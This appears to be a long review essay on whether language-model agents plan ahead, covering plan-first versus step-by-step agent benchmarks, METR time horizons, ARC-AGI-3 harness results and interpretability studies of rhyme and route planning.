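The step-by-step agent had no consistent advantage in accuracy, and it typically used two to three times as many input tokens, because the model has to reread the tool descriptions and the history before every call. Longer chains of lookups and questions with more branches made both agents less accurate, by similar amounts. Making the tools return nothing for a slightly wrong name also usually hurt both about equally. The clearest exception in favour of choosing step by step was Qwen3-235B on the Wikipedia questions, where doing so raised accuracy by 9.8 percentage points.

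These results show that a model can often write a good query plan in advance, but not that it works the plan out itself. Each prompt contained ten solved examples chosen for their similarity to the question, so a model could often have adapted an existing plan, which is what Kambhampati and colleagues think language models do.

### Fatal errors, changing states and predictable tools

Agents that planned the whole task first did well in both settings, while agents that worked step by step did worse in one and about as well in the other. Three features of the tasks probably explain these results.

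| | Servers, blocks and hospital beds | Questions answered from data |
|---|---|---|
| A failed action | Ends the run | Returns an error, and the agent can try again |
| What the agent has to track | A state that each action changes, with only an acknowledgement in return | The answers so far, which stay in the context |
| How the tools behave | Exactly as described | Mostly as described, with occasional failed searches |

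Predictable tools favour whole plans in both columns, since they rarely do anything the plan didn't anticipate. The other two rows show why acting step by step hurt performance only in the first column. A lookup changes nothing, so a bad one wastes a call but doesn't make the next call illegal.

The shop's migration has features of both. Reading the table's layout and searching the code are lookups that the agent could plan together, but making the currency column compulsory changes which orders the database will accept. Replanning only after an error would miss some problems, because the database reports no error when a command marks euro orders as lira.

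Step-by-step choice should work better on tasks with less predictable results, and *MobilityBench* (2026), which tests agents on planning real-world routes, may be an example. ReAct, which chooses its actions step by step, generally passed more of the tasks than an agent that planned first, though it used about 35% more input tokens. Otani and colleagues warn that earlier comparisons often made planning first look fragile by giving the planner no way to recover from a failure. ReAct can therefore do better in a comparison because of how the planning agent was built.

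### The comparison on reasoning models

A reasoning model can write out a complete plan before its first action even in a ReAct loop, so the gap should shrink for models trained to do this. Two of the four models in Otani and colleagues' study were reasoning models, and the table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Questions | GPT-5 mini, whole plan | GPT-5 mini, step by step | Gemini 3 Flash, whole plan | Gemini 3 Flash, step by step |
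|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | 90.1 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 87.0 |
| GrailQA | 80.4 | 78.2 | 84.5 | 69.1 |
| WebQSP | 77.1 | 75.9 | 81.5 | 79.9 |
| GraphQ | 70.4 | 70.2 | 74.9 | 57.7 |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 60.5 | 59.3 | 54.5 | 51.9 |

GPT-5 mini did about equally well whether it planned the whole sequence of calls or chose one at a time. Gemini 3 Flash scored 15 points lower on GrailQA and 17 lower on GraphQ when it chose one call at a time, and this seems to be largely because it got stuck. On GrailQA it repeated an identical call in 29.3% of questions, compared with 1.9% when it planned the whole sequence. Otani and colleagues suspect that having to write all the remaining steps after a failure pushes a model to change its approach, while choosing only the next call makes it more likely to try the same one again.

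They also say that whole plans saved output tokens for both reasoning models, but their figures support this only for GPT-5 mini. Gemini 3 Flash produced more output tokens on all five sets when it planned ahead.

These questions have no fatal errors, so they can't show whether reasoning models would also fall behind on tasks like the server one. Corrêa and colleagues' results suggest that current models would write much better whole plans than GPT-4o did. By the proof above, the score an agent could reach would rise by at least as much, but the agent might not reach it.

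*Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies current models in Sokoban and similar grid games. One copy of a model, the planner, sets subgoals and another, the actor, carries them out. In one failure, the actor misread a box as one column further right than it was, pushed right twice and made the puzzle unsolvable, although the planner had read the board correctly. The planner's and actor's readings of the game state differed at least once in 85% of the failed runs that the researchers analysed.

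Separating planning from acting can introduce new errors. Qwen3-VL-32B solved 60.1% of Sokoban puzzles when researchers trained it as a single ReAct agent, but only 50.7% when they trained it as a separate planner and actor. Training the planner and actor to notice and settle their disagreements raised their success rate to 68.4%.

They also gave actors subgoals that were impossible from the current position and recorded whether the actor handed the problem back to the planner or carried on. GPT-5.6 Sol handed it back in 0.4% of cases. This rose to 94.5% when Claude Opus 5 supplied relevant facts about the board in the prompt, while random statements about the board in the same format had no such effect. Choosing which facts are relevant is itself a hint, so the 94.5% figure probably overstates the model's ability. Even so, the model could recognise an impossible subgoal when it had the right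 description of the board.

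## Whether success on long tasks shows planning

Coding agents now finish software jobs that would take a skilled engineer most of a day, but this doesn't by itself show that they plan. The argument for planning is that early choices about data and structure decide whether the later parts will fit, so an agent that picked whatever looked good next should end up with pieces that don't work together. This holds only if an agent can't finish a long task without looking ahead, which the usual measure of task length doesn't test.

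### What a time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve of this form to the results:

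```
P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)
```

Here *t* is the time a human takes, *h* is the horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. One METR estimate puts GPT-5's horizon at 137 minutes. If β were 1, a value made up for illustration, GPT-5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human about 34 minutes, a quarter of the horizon.

The horizon does not measure how long an agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions and can often write code in one go. The calculation also does not count how many steps ahead an agent looks.

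The time a task takes people is also a loose guide to how difficult it is for a model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as the time a task takes people goes from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

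### Readings above 16 hours

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". To measure a model's horizon precisely, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it solves, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite.

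An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, so one or two results could change the estimate a lot. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, recalculated the horizons in different ways. Their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That alone would put Opus 4.6's horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

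METR presented its newer evidence on public models in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The trend remained exponential for some capabilities, but models did worse on work that required judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful.

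### How far an agent could get without foresight

LeCun's formula for compounding errors suggests that an agent could complete longer tasks without any foresight. If it uses tests to find and fix nine in ten of its mistakes, it can finish a task about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Tests don't catch every kind of mistake reliably, but the growth that METR measured may have come partly from agents using tests to find and fix their mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, combined with better logical reasoning and tool use. Logical reasoning may include planning, but agents can work reliably and fix mistakes without it.

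METR's example of a typical task lasting several hours is repeatedly debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent can't plan for problems that haven't appeared yet. It needs a record of its attempts, which it can keep in files, and error messages it can use to choose its next step.

The person who sets a task can also do part of the planning. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, so the agent doesn't have to work out what the job is. But METR excludes tasks that split easily into independent pieces, and it would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. So most of the breakdown into steps must come from the agent or from habits it learned in training.

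People and software can supply the plan for larger projects. AI Productivity reports an argument by METR's Ajeya Cotra that a month-long software project usually consists of dozens of smaller tasks, some of which agents can do in parallel. Developers can put such a breakdown in a file that lists every feature and marks each one unfinished until its tests pass. An agent that reads the file and takes the next unfinished item can work for days without a plan of its own, much as Nilsson's robot followed a ranked list of conditions.

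Long runs are hard to interpret as evidence of planning. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in late 2025 that Claude could work for more than 30 hours without human help and build a chat application similar to Slack. Those 30 hours are the agent's working time, so they aren't comparable with METR's horizons. Chat applications are also a familiar kind of program. A model can know from training that accounts come before channels and channels before messages, and it can run the program to see what is still broken.

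### Work that is harder to check

If feedback explains much of the success on long tasks, agents should do worse on work that gives them less feedback. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update on coding agents inside the company, estimates that in October 2026 they completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Months earlier, models had already succeeded on more than half of the tasks of that length in METR's suite.

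In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer. He blames the difference on benchmarks made of tasks that a program can score. The comparison exaggerates the effect of feedback, because the human times aren't comparable. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam accepts that an expert who knows the field might be up to ten times faster.

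In OpenAI's results, success rates by type of work don't neatly match the amount of feedback available either. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, where they mostly respond to what they see. But they succeeded on only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models, although compilers and tests usually provide feedback on code. The tests may miss much of what matters, or the tasks may simply be harder. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists planning experiments, research judgement and software quality among the things that agents still struggle with.

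### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3's interactive games remove most of the outside help. An agent gets no instructions, so it must discover the rules and the goal by acting, and developers can't give it a list of features. Because the games are new to the agent, a standard procedure is unlikely to work. People can solve all of them. The score compares the agent's action count with a human baseline, so trial and error lowers the score even if the agent eventually wins.

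ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one model in two harnesses, the software around the model. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises a conversation when it gets too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
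|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings, but the gap at maximum effort is still 36 points. The model is the same in both cases, so the gap comes from what the software lets it keep. Neither Astra's parameters alone nor the notes it chooses to write reliably preserve its aim from one action to the next.

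This doesn't mean that the software did the planning, because it gave Astra no rules, goals or breakdown of the game and preserved a record of Astra's own play and thinking. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasises that Astra scored 34 points more with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. If the "none" setting leaves little hidden reasoning to preserve, most of the gain at that setting must come from keeping a better record of the game, which would help an agent whether it improvises or plans.

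OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had earlier described how an agent fails without this record. At the time, ARC Prize's harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

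OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction. On the same public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI says the model spent less time thinking before each action and used more coherent strategies. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models do better with its own settings. It also reports the two changes' combined effect, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from remembering plans and how much from remembering what had happened.

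### Signs of planning in the games

Improvisation explains Astra's scores with the adapter less well than it explains a long coding run. At maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median number of actions taken by members of the public who completed the level. An agent working by trial and error would need many more actions.

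Astra's notes in one game include the sequence "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for coloured mechanisms. The sequence lengthens mechanism 8 and later shortens it again, so lengthening it is probably useful for what it allows in between. This looks like a preparatory action that Astra wrote down before taking it. But ARC Prize chose the example to illustrate Astra's notation, and does not report how often Astra's moves followed its notes.

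In a separate setup called PRO-LONG, where Astra could run code, it wrote its own search algorithms and planners. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a navigation program, then programs for combat and patrols, and another that checked its predictions against what happened. This is lookahead, although ordinary programs did the searching. Astra had to understand the game well enough to write those programs, just as the models in the PDDL experiment had to understand the domains they wrote routines for.

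The games are a favourable setting for planning because their rules are fixed and actions have predictable results. ARC Prize itself says that they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Results on the games show that a current agent can plan when it has to discover the rules itself, but not that it plans when it could rely on test results and familiar procedures.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

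To find out which explanation fits long tasks, researchers would have to keep the length fixed and change what the agent can rely on. Suppose the task is to make a shop's live ordering system accept several currencies, which takes forty steps and would take a skilled engineer eight hours. Refunds, at step 35, require the exchange rate the shop charged on each order. No earlier step uses the rate, so an agent that doesn't think ahead has no reason to store it while orders keep arriving.

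The experimenters could vary whether the agent can run tests at any time, whether it can undo its changes, and what notes it has.

| Condition | Agent that looks ahead | Agent that improvises |
|---|---|---|
| Tests at any time, copy of the shop that can be reset | Stores the rate early | Finds the gap at step 35, resets and stores the rate |
| Tests at any time, live shop | Stores the rate early | Finds the gap when the rates for earlier orders are gone |
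| Tests only at the end, live shop | Makes local mistakes, but has the rates | Makes local mistakes and lacks the rates |
| Live shop, with a developer's list that mentions the rate | Little change | Stores the rate because the list says so |

Taking away the tests would hurt both agents. If each step has a 5% chance of a local mistake, an agent has a 13% chance of completing forty steps without one. Tests that catch nine in ten mistakes raise the chance of finishing with none uncaught to 82%. A sharp drop in success without tests therefore wouldn't show that an agent had been improvising. The experimenters would also need a version of the job with the same length and number of steps, but in which no early step matters later. An agent that looks ahead should do about equally well on both versions, even on the live shop, while an improvising agent should do much worse on the version with refunds.

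Researchers should also compare how well the agent does with its own notes and with a developer's list of steps. If it does as well with its own notes, it can break down the task itself. If it succeeds only with the list, the developer's planning explains its success.

OpenAI's comparison comes closest to varying the notes, since it changed only what the model could remember. *Train An Imaginative Agent* varied feedback by changing how often models saw the Sokoban board. Neither study used tasks that would take a person hours. Reversibility is harder to isolate in games, because changing whether a player can undo a move usually changes the game. It is easier to isolate in software, where experimenters can keep the code and tests the same and remove only the version control.

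## What models' internal activations show about planning

Most of the evidence so far comes from what agents write and do, which can't reveal a plan that the model never puts into words. But researchers with access to a model's parameters can record its activations, the numbers it computes in producing its output, or change them partway through a run and let it continue.

### Reading activations and changing them

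A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict something from recorded activations. To look for a planned rhyme, they could record the activations at the end of a couplet's first line and train the probe to predict the word that the language model later uses to end the second line. If the probe succeeds on new couplets, the activations contained information about the rhyme before the second line began.

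A probe's success at predicting later output doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, imagine a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later numbers, but counting in twos takes no planning. A probe can also infer a later word itself. If the first line ends in "fright", a probe that detects this word can learn that "night" often follows.

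Interventions test whether the model uses the information in its activations. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts, such as a line that ends in "fright" and one that ends in "fear", and copy an activation from the second run into the first. If the model then ends its next line with "appear", the copied activation influenced the rhyme. Researchers can also set activations to zero (ablation) or add a vector that pushes them towards a different rhyme (steering).

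Almost any damage to a model changes its output, so an intervention is evidence of planning only if it produces the predicted change. As a control, Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, replaced the model's activations with zeros or with activations from a sentence about the weather. The model almost never switched to the rhyme they were testing for.

Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning much as Nainani and colleagues do, but they name the two effects separately. In forward planning, an internal representation causes the model to produce a particular word or concept more than one token later. In backward planning, it also causes the model to write a context that suits that word. For example, in the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and fail to produce it later if researchers remove that representation. This would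 be forward planning only, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) presented evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku has candidate rhymes ready before it starts a line of verse. They concluded that these candidates shape the whole line.

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the key experiments. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku could continue "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the activity that represented "rabbit" at the end of the first line, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. When they inserted a representation of "green", which neither rhymes nor fits, the model produced that word in place of a rhyme.

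The middle of the line changed along with its last word. "Like a starving" leads up to "rabbit" and would make no sense before "habit", so the experiment meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. Haiku also seems to have already had a second candidate word, which is closer to choosing between alternatives than storing one word would be.

However, Maar and colleagues point out that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one proprietary model, which outsiders can't reproduce. Anthropic itself said that its method reveals only part of what happens inside the model.

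### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in five open Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model completes "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", because the answer is "accountant". A model that picks the more common article regardless of the noun will write "a".

The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest models always wrote "a", and of the two in between, the larger did better. The smaller models sometimes failed even when they could find the answer. On a similar task about how many dogs remained, they could do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

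To see how the models did this, the researchers used transcoders, auxiliary models that break down part of a model's activity into separate features. Most features are inactive at any moment, and each ideally represents one concept. Before the 14-billion-parameter model wrote the article, its features for "accountant" were active, and these fed into features that favour "an".

Setting such features to zero made the models less likely to choose "an" where it was correct. Where a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Multiplying random features didn't help. Neither intervention had much effect where "a" was correct, probably because the models favour "a" anyway.

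The "accountant" feature seems to make "an" more likely largely by acting through the features that choose the article. Hanna and Ameisen tested the simpler explanation, that it does so directly because the two words go together, by freezing all the other features so that only direct effects remained. The interventions then worked much less well.

Choosing "a" or "an" to suit a planned word is backward planning, but that word comes immediately after the article. Rhyming couplets require planning further ahead, and there the same models mostly improvised. Although the larger models rhymed more than half the time, their circuits usually did little to prepare the rhyme at the start of the second line. Towards the end of that line, features that recognise an approaching line ending became active, and the model retrieved the sound it had to match from the first line.

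Hanna and Ameisen also steered models toward a different rhyme by suppressing the features for the original sound and boosting those for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. But the words they wrote before the rhyme didn't make it more likely. With the steering still on, a model was as likely to produce the new rhyme after its original line as after the line it had written under steering.

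Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to plan backward. When a model wrongly predicts "a" during training, the training text supplies "an" anyway, so the model never has to continue from its mistake. In reinforcement learning, a model does continue from its own output, which might create more pressure to plan. Hanna and Ameisen didn't test this, but it fits the view that training on whole trajectories teaches foresight.

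### Storing the rhyme and using it

Maar and colleagues reached a conclusion about rhymes that was more favourable to planning. They steered 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters and reported implicit planning in all of them. For example, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

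The steering worked on every model when applied to the last word of the first line. That is weaker evidence of planning than it seems, because the second line has to rhyme with that word. Changing how the model represents it is much like changing the prompt. A model that looked back for the sound only when choosing the rhyming word would respond the same way.

In their other, more informative test, they took a second line that a model had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed its last word and the whole first line, and had the model complete it again. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, even without the first line to rhyme with. The remaining words must therefore have made that rhyme more likely, as backward planning requires.

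The two studies may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hanna and Ameisen kept the steering on while they tested the wording, which may have hidden a small contribution from the words. Maar and colleagues removed every other source of the rhyme, so a small contribution would show. That contribution may also come from only a few words. In Gemma 2 9B, the components that carry the rhyme forward usually made a difference only towards the end of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen found a few similar cases, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

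Ma and Rui distinguished between a model storing a rhyme and using it. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. At the line break, before the second line begins, probes could decode the coming rhyme in the largest model of each family, and the signal grew with model size. But in ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

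They then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break. The table shows how often the second line switched to the other rhyme when they patched every layer at once.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
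| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3 27B relied on what it had stored at the line break. In the other 13 models, patching there changed the rhyme at most 7% of the time. Qwen3 32B and Llama-3 70B also had the information at the line break, but they still took the rhyme from the original word. A study using only probes would have concluded that all three large models were planning.

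In Gemma-3 27B, information about the rhyme moves from the line's last word to the line break. Patching the last word works in the early layers but stops working around layer 30, just as patching the line break begins to work. Five attention heads, components that copy information between tokens, account for most of the transfer. These figures come from only five pairs of prompts. The best single layer gave a rate of 63%, with a confidence interval from 48% to 78%.

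Consistent with this, Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3 27B. Size alone can't explain the difference, since a 9-billion-parameter model has the mechanism and a 70-billion-parameter model doesn't.

Ma and Rui's patching test is evidence of forward planning, but it measures only which rhyme ends the line, so it doesn't show whether Gemma built the rest of the line to suit that rhyme. Gemma may also have copied only a sound to the line break, without choosing a word.

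### How far ahead a chain of thought can see

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) probed activations throughout chains of thought, which can run to thousands of tokens, compared with about eight between the line break and the rhyming word in a couplet. They trained probes to predict the next tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer. They used 12 kinds of task and two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on the tasks by reinforcement learning.

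One task asked whether a particular digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. For the smaller model, the probe's accuracy stayed near chance (50%) while the model counted, and passed 90% only when the model had counted the last digit. Another task asked whether two points in a network are connected, and the probe could read the answer only once the model had traced a complete path or loop. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models don't plan far ahead and mostly work out one step at a time.

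These two tasks can't settle whether models plan ahead, though. Someone can plan to count the sevens in a long number and then check whether the total is even, but they won't know the answer until the end. Their plan is a procedure, so a probe for the final answer wouldn't detect it.

Xu and colleagues' other probes test more directly whether models plan ahead. The probes' accuracy in predicting later tokens fell quickly with distance, and the probes could not reliably estimate from the activations how long the reasoning would be. Length should be easier to predict if the model has a full outline, although a model could have an outline without knowing the exact words or how many it would need.

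On easier questions, the activations did contain an early hint of the answer. The hint was less accurate than the model's immediate answers, so the researchers interpreted it as a first impression rather than the result of planned reasoning. It still let them skip the reasoning on 16.2% of the questions in a common-sense test and 12.4% in a general-knowledge test, with an overall loss in accuracy of only 0.03.

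### An agent on a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied similar methods to an agent. The agent, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, could see a whole grid and had to reach a goal on it by choosing one move at a time. On 7×7 grids, 97.3% of its moves lay on a shortest route, compared with 78.7% on 15×15 grids. Every move was optimal when there were no walls, and two thirds were in the most maze-like grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the agent wasn't relying on a particular direction or layout.

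In some grids, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key first, which it did in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent picked up the key in only 17% of runs, so it mostly skipped this preparatory step when it wasn't needed. However, the prompt explained what the symbols for keys and doors meant, and fetching a key to open a door is common in games.

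Even with the door gone and the key useless, 75% of the agent's wasted moves went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the agent picked up the key in 67% of runs. An agent that compared the routes by their consequences would have had no reason to prefer either. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress.

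The researchers then used probes to reconstruct the agent's internal map of the grid. Before the model reasoned, a probe could identify about 70% to 75% of the squares. The probe typically placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was poor at locating walls. On average, 58% of the agent's suboptimal moves would have been optimal on the reconstructed grid. Many of its errors may therefore have come from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal, though some of that agreement must be chance because there are only four possible moves.

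To look for a plan, the researchers trained another probe to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't base later predictions on earlier ones. The table shows how often it got a whole run of moves right.

| Moves predicted correctly in a row | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |
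| 7 | 3.8% | Lower than before reasoning | 0.006% |

After reasoning, the model's activations contained more information about the next move and less about later moves. The share of grid squares that the probe identified correctly also fell, from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues think that reasoning shifts the model's focus from the general route to the immediate choice. This roughly fits an agent that starts with a vague idea of the route and decides each step when it gets there.

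The long-range figures are small. In a test set of 300 runs, 7.3% is about 22. Random guessing is also too easy a baseline to beat, because moves on a grid often repeat. A probe that detected only that the goal was far to the right could predict "right" five times and sometimes be correct. A fairer baseline would predict moves from only the positions of the agent and the goal.

The interventions gave less support than the probes. The researchers patched in activations from a grid where the agent or the goal had moved. The agent's choice changed only when they patched every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the model output its move. Patching a single layer at the positions where the probes had decoded the map had no effect. They didn't try to change the plan itself, so nobody knows whether the information about later moves influences those moves.

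### The path not taken

All of these probes look for something the model went on to do. Lookahead also involves alternatives that the agent rejects, and Sion designed the framework *Before the Choice* around them. It separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- **Content:** the activations contain information about a possible future.
- **Computation:** the model constructs or updates that future while it is deciding.
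- **Causal guidance:** the information affects the choice.

The probes on Arghal and colleagues' agent are evidence of content, whereas the patching of Gemma-3 27B is evidence of guidance.

Sion tested only content. Google's Gemma-4-31B read a description of a small network in which two starting actions, A and B, each led along a separate path to rewards, and it had to name the better action immediately. Sion excluded three other models because they did little better than chance when screened on the simplest version. Gemma got all 60 of the simplest problems right in a further check, and 48 of 60 when the paths were four steps long.

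Sion tested whether a probe could find the path that Gemma didn't choose. The first target was the last state on that path, but in 300 trial networks this state always had the smallest reward in the prompt, so a probe could have identified it from the reward alone. Sion replaced it with the state two steps along the path, and set the method and the standard for success in advance. The probe succeeded on a pair of related networks only if it picked the right state out of six in both. It succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, slightly below the 2.8% expected from guessing. A baseline that used only simple features of the prompt and Gemma's choice succeeded on 19.5%.

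That negative result is weak evidence about Gemma, because the probe couldn't reliably identify even states that the prompt named directly. A better probe found the rejected state in up to 69% of pairs, but this is also weak evidence. There were only two states at that depth, one on each path, so a probe that recognised the chosen state could identify the other by elimination. A control that did exactly this reached 82%.

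Sion's last design fixed that flaw. The rejected path now split in two, with one branch leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. In paired networks, the branches swapped roles, but the chosen path and the state-name information given to the probe stayed the same. The probe picked the rewarded branch 52.1% of the time, which isn't significantly better than chance. On the chosen path, it identified the correct state from 12 candidates 88.6% of the time.

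The probe could read Gemma's chosen path from its activations, but not the path it rejected. This fits a model that doesn't compare futures, but it isn't proof. Gemma might have represented the rejected path in a form that the probe couldn't read, or solved the task by working backward from the largest reward, which wouldn't require the other path. It also had to answer without written reasoning, where a current agent would do most of its comparing. When the swapped rules came earlier in the prompt, the probe reached 70%, although Sion treats this result as exploratory. He stopped before testing computation or guidance.

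### From a line of verse to hundreds of actions

The rhyme experiments show that a model producing text one token at a time can still represent a later word and choose earlier words to suit it. Claude 3.5 Haiku did this across a line, and Qwen-3 14B did it across one word. These results count against the argument that language models can't plan because they predict only the next token.

The rhyming results are much weaker evidence about agents, partly because they involve planning over a shorter distance. Eight tokens separate the line break from the rhyme, while a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls and read a long result after each one. Rhyming is also easier because the model can see from the first line what the second must end with. An agent migrating a shop's database has to work out for itself that refunds, thirty steps later, will need today's exchange rate.

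Plans that exist only in activations disappear if the harness deletes the text that produced them. This may partly explain why GPT-5.6 Sol did much better at ARC-AGI-3 when OpenAI preserved its earlier reasoning.

Researchers could run the rhyme experiment on an agent. They would write two versions of the request to add currencies to the shop, one with refunds and one without, then record the activations from the version with refunds and patch them into a run on the other. The refund code at step 35 would correspond to the word "rabbit", and storing the exchange rate at step 3 would correspond to "like a starving". If the patched agent starts storing the rate, the representation of a later step has influenced an earlier one.

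Researchers would have to patch every token of the request that mentions refunds, because an agent could look back at the request the way Llama-3 70B looks back at the rhyming word. If the agent writes in its reasoning that refunds will need the rate, that note may cause the later action, so the researchers should also delete the note and see whether the agent still stores the rate.
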